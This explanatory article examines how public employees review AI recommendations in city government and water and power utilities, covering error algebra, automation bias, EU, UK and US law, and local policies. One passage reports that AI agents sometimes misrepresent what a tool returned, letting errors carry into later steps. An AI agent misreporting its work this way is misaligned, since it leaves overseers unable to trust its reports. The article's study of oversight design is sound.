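# Human review of AI recommendations in city government and public utilities

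## What AI recommends to cities and utilities, and what a reviewer can change

In human review of AI recommendations, a public employee accepts, changes or rejects what an AI system proposes before an agency acts on it. Cities, counties and public utilities now use AI systems to screen reports of child abuse, set chemical doses, check building permits and draft local laws. The usual answer to concerns about errors is that a person reviews every case. How much protection this gives depends on what the reviewer can see and change, and on how often their changes are right.

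Here, a *recommendation* is any AI output that proposes a decision: a score, a ranking, a setting, a draft rule or a next action. The *reviewer* is the employee who must accept, change or reject it, and an *override* is a reviewer's decision that departs from the recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which people often conflate when they talk about AI. Review belongs between the recommendation and the decision, because once the software has executed something, a reviewer can at best repair it.

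### Four kinds of recommendation

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score in its child-protection office since 2016. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate, aided by a score from 1 to 20 from software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The default is to investigate if the score is 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16, and not to investigate if the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override either default, and the department said that they regularly do. The investigator who later visits the family never sees the score, so it directly affects only the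 decision whether to investigate.

At some wastewater plants, software recommends settings such as a chlorine dose or a blower speed, sometimes through a notification on the operator's phone, and the operator accepts or declines them. Two engineers at the consultancy Jacobs describe this in Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*. Such a system runs in *advisory mode*, which means nothing changes until an operator enters or confirms the value. With traffic cameras, software reads a licence plate and drafts a ticket, and an officer or clerk approves or discards it before the city mails it. AI also drafts free text. In Kingsland, Georgia, the city manager had ChatGPT draft ordinances that the council went on to adopt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*.

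Reviewers can check the AI's output much more easily in some of these cases than in others. The clerk has the photograph and can compare the plate with the software's reading. The plant operator has to wait for laboratory results, which take one to three days for bacteria at the Wilmington, Delaware, plant, according to the Jacobs engineers' account. A call screener may never learn whether a score was right, because the event it predicts is up to two years away and the county's own intervention can alter the outcome. A draft ordinance has no single correct version to compare it with, a difficulty that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi raise about open-ended AI output generally in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Any clause may contain a mistake, and the draft may also omit a clause it needs.

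### Scoring tools and agents

A scoring tool gives one output for each decision, while an *AI agent* carries out a task in several steps, using tools or data and proposing or taking actions along the way.

*Agentic AI In The Water Sector* (Dhanasekar and Moskovitz, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that looks for leaks. It detects an unusual night-time flow in one district of the pipe network and compares the signal with acoustic sensor readings. If the match is close enough, it looks up the pipe's material, diameter and age in the utility's map database, checks which repair crews are free, and drafts a work order with a likely location and a parts list. The distribution manager gets a notification to "Review & Approve" only after the draft is ready, and can refuse the order. But if the agent retrieved the neighbouring pipe's record and put the wrong diameter on the order, the order would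 look normal, and the manager would have to repeat the lookup to find the error.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch errors of this sort. They point to agents that call a tool with the wrong parameters or misrepresent what it returned, and the mistake then carries into later steps. If each of five steps is right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, the finished order is right about 90% of the time.

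Showing the reviewer every step of an agent's work helps little, because the record is long and technical and grows faster than a person can read it. Frequent requests for permission cause what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Theirs is a position paper, though, and much of its direct evidence on agents comes from software developers. How far it applies to a water utility's control room is a matter of judgement for now.

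Most agents in use seem to work under fairly close human supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Even in a ten-step run, a final approval screen may hide the first nine steps from the reviewer. The 2026 paper also reports that two systems only 0.3 points apart in accuracy when working alone needed 39.2% and 29.6% human review to reach the same 76% reliability target. An agency therefore cannot work out how many reviewers it needs from a system's accuracy figure.

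### Approving, monitoring and auditing

An agency can place its reviewer at three points. Under case-by-case approval, the narrow sense of "human in the loop", nothing happens until the reviewer agrees, as with the Allegheny call screener. Under monitoring, or "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while someone watches and can step in. Under auditing, staff examine a batch of decisions after the fact. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes all three, starting from the premise that people cannot approve each action once agents run long chains of them. It recommends matching the form of oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

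Approval offers the most control over each case but takes the most staff time; the Allegheny intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day. Monitoring requires sustained attention and a process slow enough for someone to stop. Auditing comes too late to prevent a mistake in an individual case. A city can refund a wrong ticket afterward, but a utility cannot recover water it has already discharged. Auditing can, however, expose patterns that no single case would show. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a "real-time" layer of oversight, in which people correct single outputs, and a "systemic" layer above it, in which they watch aggregate results and respond by retraining or redesigning the system.

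The label on an arrangement can overstate the person's control. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an opaque agent commits an irreversible action and only then asks, the person has been notified but has no control. A utility can also combine arrangements. Dhanasekar and Moskovitz suggest that it might let an agent adjust a chemical dose by up to 10% without asking and require approval for anything larger, which makes the operator a monitor within that limit and an approver beyond it. Setting the limit is also a form of oversight, and it happens before the agent starts. Software developers oversee their coding agents in advance too, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) lists prior limits and joint planning alongside live monitoring and review afterwards.

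### How review goes wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss problems it doesn't flag, despite contrary evidence. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice. For example, a screener might send an investigator to a family because the default is "investigate", even though the details of the call suggest that no investigation is needed. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem that the system didn't flag. WSFL-TV reports that Tucson's water department uses AI to identify the pipes most likely to fail. Engineers there would make an error of omission if the list left out a pipe that was about to burst and they relied on the list despite seeing signs of trouble. A count of overrides would not include this error, because there was no recommendation to reject.

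The opposite fault is *under-reliance*, which means rejecting correct advice. *Selective adherence* combines the two faults, as the reviewer follows advice that fits an existing belief and ignores advice that does not. *Rubber-stamping* means approving recommendations without examining them. It differs from automation bias, in which a reviewer may examine a case closely and still give the machine's advice too much weight. The two are difficult to tell apart from outside, and both can look like careful review of a very good system's recommendations.

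### Measuring whether review helps

Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can introduce errors. A worked example shows how easily it can add more errors than it removes.

Suppose a system issues 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. The reviewer overrides 40% of the wrong recommendations (the *detection rate*), which corrects 20 errors and leaves 30. The reviewer also overrides 4% of the correct recommendations (the *false override rate*), which turns 38 of the 950 correct recommendations into wrong decisions. The agency ends up with 30 + 38 = 68 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if it had accepted every recommendation without review.

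The example assumes that overriding a correct recommendation produces a wrong decision and that overriding a wrong one produces a right decision. This is always true for a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to issue a ticket. It may not be true for a chemical dose, because an operator may replace a good recommended setting with another that works as well, or a bad setting with another bad one.

The general condition takes one line of algebra. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate. Without review, a share *e* of decisions is wrong. With review, the wrong share is *e*(1 − *d*), the errors that slip through, plus (1 − *e*)*f*, the correct recommendations that the reviewer spoils. Review lowers the number of wrong decisions only if

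*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Review helps only if the error rate times the detection rate exceeds the share of correct recommendations times the false override rate. In the example, the first product is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020 and the second is 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038, so review does harm. To break even, this reviewer would have to lower the false override rate to about 2.1% or raise the detection rate to 76%.

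The condition gets harder to meet as the system improves. When the system's error rate is 10%, the same reviewer reduces the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 96. When it is 1%, the reviewer increases the number from 10 to about 46. A reviewer who was worth having when an agency bought its software may add more errors than they correct after a few upgrades, even if they review just as well as before.

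The reviewer in the example need not be careless. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person who forms a judgement independently of the AI and then decides whether to defer when the two disagree. This person detects an error by reaching a correct judgement and keeping to it, and makes a false override by keeping to a mistaken one. A reviewer might be right 80% of the time alone, keep a correct view against wrong advice half the time, and keep a mistaken view against correct advice one time in five. The detection rate would then be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% and the false override rate 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, the same as the figures above. Telling this reviewer to be more sceptical would probably raise both rates. At the extreme, a reviewer who ignored the system would catch 40 of the 50 errors but overturn 190 correct recommendations, leaving 200 wrong decisions.

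All of this counts every wrong decision as equally bad, but agencies may have good reason to give some errors more weight. Leaving a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit. In the example, the reviewer corrects 20 wrong recommendations and overturns 38 right ones, so review would be worth having if each correction mattered more than 1.9 times as much as each new error.

Agencies and vendors more often publish the *override rate*, which is the share of all recommendations that reviewers override, rightly or wrongly, or its complement, the acceptance rate. In the example, the reviewer overrides 20 + 38 = 58 recommendations, or 5.8%. The same rate could leave anywhere from 8 wrong decisions, if the overrides include all 50 errors, to 108, if they include none. The table compares four reviewers of the same 1,000 recommendations.

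| Reviewer | Errors corrected (of 50) | Correct recommendations spoiled (of 950) | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| The worked example | 20 | 38 | 5.8% | 68 |
| A more discerning reviewer | 45 | 13 | 5.8% | 18 |
| Ignores the system, right 80% of the time | 40 | 190 | 23% | 200 |

Published acceptance rates do not show how often staff were right to accept or override a recommendation. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), staff accepted 61% of the automatic "investigate" flags between December 2016 and November 2018. They overrode the other 39%, but the summary's figure does not show how many of those families the county should have visited. The Jacobs engineers report acceptance rates from about 40% at one wastewater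 plant to nearly 100% at another, but give no count of wrong recommendations at either. In Raleigh, North Carolina, where AI agents work on the city's internal IT help desk, staff accepted 98% of AI-written incident summaries unchanged, according to a press release from the vendor, ServiceNow, titled *Raleigh, North Carolina, reduces IT service desk costs by 66%*. The rate could be that high because the summaries were accurate or because staff did not read them.

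To measure the detection rate, an agency has to know which recommendations were wrong. It can sometimes learn this from later events. Otherwise it can run a *seeded error test*, in which it adds recommendations it knows are wrong to the reviewer's queue and counts how many the reviewer overrides. To measure the false override rate, it needs a second set of recommendations that it knows are correct. For an AI agent, both measurements cover only the points where the agent pauses for human review.

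## What laws and written policies require of the reviewer

Laws and policies set out what a reviewer is expected to do, but they are poor evidence of what happens in practice, because an agency can comply with many of them just by giving someone the power to reject a recommendation. Nearly all were written for systems that produce a score or a single output, and they are hard to apply to AI agents.

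### Green's survey of 41 policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) covers 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty-three are laws or bills and eight are official guidance. The other ten are manuals, policies and court rulings about risk scores in American criminal justice and about the Allegheny child-protection tool.

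Green sorted the documents by how much they require of the reviewer. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and most of those give the people affected a right to human intervention afterwards. Fourteen stress that the official keeps discretion. Allegheny County, for instance, assured the public that its supervisors had full discretion over screening decisions. Only seven require human input to be "meaningful", and none defines the word precisely. Green drew three conditions from them: the reviewer has the competence and authority to disagree, understands how the system works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on the system's output.

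These counts describe Green's collection better than rules worldwide. He found the documents by searching for recent legislation and reading academic and news coverage, and he deliberately added papers on two controversial kinds of American tools. Those papers make up ten of the fourteen documents about discretion.

His first objection is that people cannot do what the policies ask. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions with any nominal human involvement. Giving reviewers discretion does little better, in his reading of the research, because people, including experts, follow wrong advice and overrule good advice. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes led people to trust it more when it was wrong. Much of this evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory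 tasks, so it applies more directly to a call screener than to a plant operator.

The second objection is that requiring human oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable and shifts the blame for their errors to the people who use them. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors, who chose and supplied the tool, bore more responsibility than the detective who used it.

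Green reports that the EU's former data protection working party and the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) both suggested that a decision may count as solely automated if the human reviewer agrees with the system too often. But reviewers may agree often because the system is usually right. Green argues that if officials expect to override an algorithm often, they should improve it or stop using it.

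### Proof before adoption, and the case for discretion

Green proposes that agencies be required to prove that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm for a high-stakes decision. An agency would first publish its case that the use crosses no ethical "red line", that the decision suits an algorithm, and that the algorithm has passed rigorous tests for that task. It would then have to show that people can oversee the algorithm, using laboratory experiments with members of the public and then with the practitioners who would use it. The public or an elected body would approve or reject the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on surveillance technology under a 2018 ordinance. The agency would keep monitoring overrides after adoption. At the time, Green found no policy that required anyone to test the person and the algorithm together before adoption.

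Small agencies would struggle with this. A town with two permit clerks can't run an informative experiment on them, so it would have to rely on results from elsewhere, but Green notes that practitioners' responses depend on local details.

Someone who accepts Green's evidence may still want a person in the process, because discretion protects people whose circumstances are unusual. An algorithm applies its rules to the data it has. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on public benefits from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, points out that whether someone "needs" a service or "intends" to deceive the government is a matter of judgement. It adds that the data behind such systems often represents disabled people badly. Accountability is another reason. *Humans in the Loop*, from the London Office of Technology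 and Innovation (LOTI), which works with the capital's councils, observes that a council can't hold a language model to account as it can an officer. Residents may also prefer a human decision, even if it is worse.

Average accuracy does not settle this argument, because a reviewer who worsens more ordinary decisions than they improve might still be the only protection for a family whose situation the data does not describe. An agency could try to keep that protection and limit the harm by allowing an override only when the reviewer can name a relevant fact that the system lacked. Green's evidence suggests that reviewers may discount the unusual fact even then, because people give extra weight to whatever an algorithm highlights. He prefers to leave a decision wholly to people when it depends on individual judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If the algorithm is trustworthy, he would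 add it to such a decision only where research shows that it helps.

An employer can also take discretion away without changing the rule that grants it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a profiling algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they often could not use it because they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

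The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. By that definition, a reviewer who adds more errors than they correct does not provide meaningful oversight, however conscientious they are. The EDPS does not present this definition as an interpretation of the law, and the legal tests mostly concern the reviewer's position and powers.

### The EU AI Act

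The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing a high-risk system between its supplier and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 mainly requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the city or utility that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

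Neither article sets a minimum detection rate or requires the user to measure the actual rate. A utility could train its operators thoroughly, give them a stop button, keep every log and still not know whether they notice bad advice. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition. It generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

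Whether these duties apply depends on what the system is for. An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, and serving as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Software that recommends a disinfectant dose could count as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, but software that only lowers a blower's electricity costs probably would not. Checking building permits and drafting by-laws are not on the list. Even in a listed area, a tool that only does preparatory work for a human decision can be exempt from the high-risk rules.

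The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The original Act gave systems intended for public authorities a longer grace period, to August 2030, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils.

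A city that buys a product built on another company's language model may still have trouble meeting the standard. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, found that the Act gives suppliers limited practical guidance. They also warn that if the model's developer withholds technical information, the organisation using the product will lack it too and may struggle to oversee the product. They studied recruitment at a bank, but a council's benefits office that buys a similar product would depend on its suppliers in the same way.

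### When a decision counts as "solely automated"

European data protection law focuses on whether a person took part in the decision at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Because the regulation covers only personal data, it can apply to decisions about who gets housing but not to decisions about how much chlorine to add to drinking water.

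Adding a token human reviewer does not exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's guidelines require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. Shoosmiths describes a recent Austrian ruling in which the safeguards that counted against a finding of "solely automated" included training advisers to make independent assessments, routine human scrutiny of results, record-keeping, and discussing the outcome with the person concerned.

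The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rule in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. An organisation therefore cannot avoid Article 22 simply by having one body calculate the score and another sign the decision.

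The same reasoning could apply to a public agency that buys a risk score and expects its staff to follow it. How strongly staff draw on the score is a question of fact, and records of staff overriding it would be relevant but not conclusive evidence. The EDPS recommends that organisations whose operators rely heavily on recommendations presume the system is deciding on its own and set up their oversight accordingly.

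The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can specify kinds of involvement that do or do not count as meaningful. In January 2026, the law firm Shoosmiths expected the change to take effect early that year.

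The Act also narrows the restriction on solely automated decisions. Under the old rule, such a decision was unlawful unless an exception applied, which gave councils a strong reason to put an officer into the process. The new rule keeps that restriction only for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity. For other decisions, a council may rely on the system alone if it has a lawful basis, tells people about the decision, lets them contest it and offers human intervention on request.

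The reviewer's job may therefore move from approving each case to hearing complaints. An officer who reviews on request sees only the cases that people contest, and Green argues that many people lack the means or knowledge to use rights of this kind. The ICO's guidance already says that human review should usually come after the automated decision and concern the actual outcome, so choosing the system's input data does not count as reviewing its decision.

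Until now, inquiries into automated decisions have often ended once an officer was found to be involved. Shoosmiths recount that in 2023 the ICO reported no current concerns about automated decisions on benefits and housing, largely because it had found none made without human involvement.

### American law

No single federal statute governs how American public bodies use AI, and most state laws on government use of AI apply only to state agencies. According to *AI in City Hall* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, the inventory, procurement and risk-assessment rules in Maryland, Connecticut, Kentucky, California and Washington apply mainly to state agencies. Cities can copy those rules but don't have to follow them.

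Texas is an exception. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act applies to cities and counties as well as to the state. It requires them to disclose certain uses of AI to the public and restricts government social scoring and some biometric identification. Separate Texas provisions require local governments to adopt the state Department of Information Resources' AI code of ethics and its minimum risk-management standards for "heightened scrutiny" systems. The Act does not address how an employee reviews an AI recommendation, but the department's standards could.

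Washington State requires local agencies to provide human review, but only for facial recognition. Green cites a 2020 law that lets state and local agencies use the technology in certain circumstances if high-impact decisions are "subject to meaningful human review". He counts it among the policies that expect the reviewer to have the competence and authority to override the system. Colorado's law on agencies' use of facial recognition contains the same phrase, according to Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban.

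Constitutional due process gives some protection in every state, at least where an agency decides who is eligible for benefits. The person affected is generally entitled to notice, reasons and a hearing before a human officer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that agencies often fail to provide these when an algorithm is involved, and that hearing officers often defer to the system, so automation bias can affect the appeal as well as the original decision. Errors can be expensive, as in Michigan, where the state's liability over a faulty system for detecting unemployment fraud came to $75 million.

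### Four local documents compared

Human oversight is a standard part of American local AI policies. The Benton Institute's *AI in Local Government*, which covers public documents from 21 cities and counties, lists it among five common themes. The wording and legal force of these policies vary considerably from place to place.

The *Model Municipal Ordinance* is a template that a town can adopt. In Centralia, Missouri, the board of aldermen unanimously passed a binding ordinance on staff use of generative AI, according to KBIA's *'An extra layer of protection'*. Georgia has issued a voluntary 56-page playbook for cities and counties. NewsBreak's *Georgia issues AI playbook for cities and counties* summarises it and carries a warning that AI tools helped prepare the summary and can make mistakes. The London document, the Shoosmiths report, is legal guidance and is not binding, though the law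 it explains is.

| Document | Who reviews | What they must check | What the agency must record | Does anyone test the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Municipal Ordinance* | A "qualified municipal employee" | AI outputs, before using them in a decision | A public list of systems, their purposes and the departments responsible, updated yearly | No |
| Centralia's ordinance, as KBIA describes it | The employee using the AI | The accuracy of generated content | Written permission for AI images, audio and video | None reported |
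| Georgia's playbook, as NewsBreak describes it | A person, for high-risk uses | High-risk uses get "deeper review" | A public register of major uses (suggested) | None reported |
| Shoosmiths for London Councils | An officer with the authority and competence to change the decision | The actual outcome, on more than a token basis | System design, impact assessments and continuing records | The council should train reviewers and assess their quality |

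The model ordinance defines "human review" as a process in which the employee "evaluates and verifies AI-generated outputs" before they inform or make a final decision. A clerk can verify a traffic ticket this way, but a call screener can only check the facts that went into a risk score and compare the score with what the caller said. Read literally, the definition would therefore prevent the score from informing the decision at all. The ordinance also requires employees to exercise independent judgement, but it does not define "qualified" or require any record that they exercised that judgement. A resident who appealed would be entitled to a "meaningful human review" of the decision, but the ordinance does not guarantee a record of what the first reviewer looked at.

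It is also unclear how this definition applies to an AI agent. In the leak-detection example, the ordinance does not specify whether someone must verify the pipe record the agent looked up as well as the finished work order. The British government's AI Playbook, a voluntary guide for civil servants that Shoosmiths quote, has a rule better suited to agents. It calls for a person to review before generative AI does anything destructive or irreversible, such as sending an email or modifying a record. This review would come before the agent's riskiest steps, but it would not show the reviewer the earlier lookups.

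Centralia's rule is narrower and easier to enforce. Anyone who uses generative AI must be able to verify its output, so the person who asked for the text also checks it. Supervisors decide how far their staff may use it, and employees who go beyond the authorised uses can be disciplined or dismissed. The reported penalties apply to staff, not to whoever chose the software. LOTI doubts that it's fair to make frontline staff liable for checking AI, for much the same reason that Green objects to blaming the detective in Detroit.

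Georgia's playbook sorts uses into low, moderate, high and prohibited risk. Any use that affects benefits, jobs, safety or access to services counts as high risk and needs human oversight. A stricter standard from the Georgia Technology Authority requires qualified staff at state executive agencies to review and validate everything that generative AI produces for them, including summaries and code. That standard does not apply to a city such as Kingsland, whose manager had ChatGPT draft ordinances.

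Of the four, only the London guidance addresses how well the reviewer performs. The law firm Shoosmiths reasons that data protection law covers the quality of an organisation's human measures and requires the organisation to be able to show that it complies. A flawed review might therefore satisfy a technical reading of Article 22 but still breach the wider duty of accountability. Shoosmiths concludes that councils have an active duty to train and "quality assess" their reviewers. It infers this duty from general principles and gives no method or pass mark for the assessment. A seeded error test would be one way for a council to meet the duty.

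Record-keeping duties can also come from laws that aren't about AI. In Florida, according to Jones Walker, prompts, outputs, chat histories and logs may qualify as public records, depending on their content and use. An agency that keeps them has a better chance of reconstructing what a reviewer saw.

### Whether agencies have the staff to comply

Many local governments have no policy to comply with. In a national survey by Tyler Technologies, which sells software to governments, only a third of public-sector leaders had a defined AI policy or framework, while almost half were experimenting with AI tools. KBIA, which reported the figures, gave no response rate. Leaders interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, so the true share with a policy could be lower.

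Asheville, North Carolina, has had a generative AI policy since May 2024, but most other municipalities in the area have no formal public policy, according to WHQR's *AI is creeping into WNC governments* (2026). The former city manager approved Asheville's policy at staff level, and the elected council has not taken a position on the city's internal use of AI. Green's proposal would have required a public decision before any high-stakes use.

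Training is also scarce. Mondaq's *AI Adoption In State And Local Government* cites a MissionSquare Research Institute survey in which roughly 60% of state and local employees who use AI reported no formal training. Those employees may mostly be drafting emails rather than reviewing risk scores, so the figure does not measure how many official reviewers lack training. But it suggests that many offices would struggle to meet a rule requiring a "qualified" employee if the term were defined.

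It is also unclear what the training should cover. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban write that research does not yet show which form of oversight works in benefits offices or which skills reviewers need. They recommend dedicated staff with enough time to analyse and overturn decisions, and continued monitoring of whether this works. They cite Green's article to support the claim that human oversight improves outcomes, although he concluded that most of the evidence is against that claim.

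Time may be the hardest resource to provide, because agencies often buy these systems to save it. The Allegheny intake office makes 80 or more screening decisions a day, so an independent ten-minute check of each one would take over 13 hours of staff time daily. None of the three American documents, as written or as reported, sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum caseload for a reviewer.

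## How water and power utilities review AI advice

Operators in treatment plants and grid control rooms have some advantages over office reviewers when they review AI advice. Instruments measure how the equipment responds to each change, and many of the limits are numerical. But operators may have only minutes to decide, and a faulty reading that led to bad advice may also appear on their screens.

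The main official guidance for this setting is *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. The two agencies wrote the guidance with seven partner bodies and released it on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025). WaterISAC, the American water sector's information-sharing centre, told utilities about it the next day in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025). The guidance is voluntary, unlike the EU AI Act's rules for some of the same kinds of software.

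### How a recommendation reaches the operator

Sensors in a plant measure quantities such as flow, pressure and chlorine. Local controllers use the readings to run pumps and valves, and a supervisory system, usually called SCADA, displays the readings on screens where operators can change settings. CISA and ASD's ACSC place most predictive AI within these operational systems, where it may flag a failing machine or recommend a setting. Large language models typically run on the utility's business network, sometimes using data that staff have exported from the plant.

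The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI software and the software has no standing connection back in. They would also like the system's performance to appear on the screens that operators already use. Keeping the software out of the control network helps protect the plant from hackers. It also enforces advisory mode, because the software cannot enter a setting itself.

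For slower decisions, the agencies suggest putting recommendations through the utility's existing process for approving changes. If software predicts that a generator will fail within a month, a supervisor can ask for the evidence and schedule the work like any other maintenance request. The agencies give a fictional example of such a system, with targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. A utility could meet all three targets without knowing whether its engineers reject mistaken predictions.

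Independent accounts of advisory mode in daily use are hard to find. The Jacobs engineers, who describe its use at wastewater plants, are consultants writing in the trade press. Xylem Vue, which sells water-management software, describes a gradual approach in Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations* (July 2026). In this approach, utilities start with advisory systems, decide which critical decisions need human validation, and automate more as trust and organisational maturity grow.

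Trust is a weak reason to automate. Operators may come to trust a system that has been right through months of ordinary weather, but those months are little evidence of how it will perform in a flood. A better basis would be a record of what the system advised, what the operators did and what happened to the water, including on days with difficult conditions. Andrew Bordine, who heads grid automation at the contractor Actalent, takes a stricter view in the trade magazine POWER. He argues that a person should always make the final call, even as the software improves, and that utilities should first test it on a "digital twin", a model of the system with no physical connection to the grid.

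### Automatic control within limits

Some AI systems change plant settings themselves. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise utilities to limit such control unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI does update the control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and changes in the plant's state to trigger human involvement. For example, a water plant might let software keep a chlorine dose between 1.8 and 2.2 milligrams per litre. The software would alert the operator if it calculated a dose outside that range, if two chlorine instruments disagreed, or if the plant switched to a different river intake.

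Dhanasekar and Moskovitz suggest a rule that would let an agent adjust a dose by up to 10% without approval. If each change is measured from the current dose, five 10% cuts in a row would lower it from 2.0 to about 1.2 milligrams per litre, a fall of 41%, without any approval. A fixed band or a cap on the total daily change prevents this. Neither protects against a small, persistent error inside the band, so someone still has to look at the longer trend.

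### Alarms, manual fallback and the operator's licence

AI systems also raise alarms, and an operator who gets too many false ones may stop investigating. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error. They advise utilities to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose software checks 200 pumps a day for 50 days, and the pump is about to fail in 10 of those 10,000 checks. If the software flags 90% of failing pumps and 1% of healthy ones, it raises 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones. An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right about 11 times out of 12 but would miss all 9 failures the software detected.

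The agencies also warn about the opposite problem, that operators who depend on the AI may fail to act when it doesn't alert them. A utility can reduce that danger by keeping its ordinary alarms, such as one for pressure below a fixed limit, running independently of the AI.

A plant needs another way to run when its AI fails, so the agencies recommend setting performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. For chlorine, conventional automation could mean a controller that keeps the dose proportional to the flow. The agencies also advise utilities to negotiate contracts that let operators switch off AI features in specified conditions and that require vendors to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

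Manual fallback works only if the staff can still run the plant by hand. The agencies expect heavy reliance on AI to erode that skill. CIGRÉ, an international association of power-system engineers, is similarly concerned that with less human oversight, people may understand less about how AI-driven outcomes affect operations. Advisory mode helps somewhat because the operator stays involved, but copying a number from one screen to another gives the operator little practice in choosing one. Regular shifts without the AI would provide better practice.

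American states certify operators of public drinking-water plants, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) certifies operators in the main transmission control rooms. An operator who accepts an AI system's setting is still responsible for running the plant safely, and CISA and its partners also say that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. Green's objection about misplaced blame applies here too. The operator may have had no say in choosing the software, and can fairly be held responsible for its advice only if the utility provides the time and instruments to check it.

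### A worked check: should the plant use less chlorine?

In this example, which uses invented figures, a drinking-water plant adds 2.0 milligrams of chlorine to each litre. Reactions with impurities normally consume 0.9, leaving 1.1, called the residual, to disinfect the water as it passes through a contact tank. This morning the online analyser shows a residual of 1.5. The software infers that impurities now consume only 0.5 and recommends cutting the dose to 1.6, which should bring the residual back to 1.1.

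The operator starts with the sensor data, checking whether the analyser's reading jumped suddenly and whether anything else changed, such as the temperature or cloudiness of the incoming water. Nothing else has changed, so the operator tests a sample with a handheld kit, which gives 1.1. The analyser is probably reading 0.4 too high. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to validate AI output in this way, using other sensors and their own senses.

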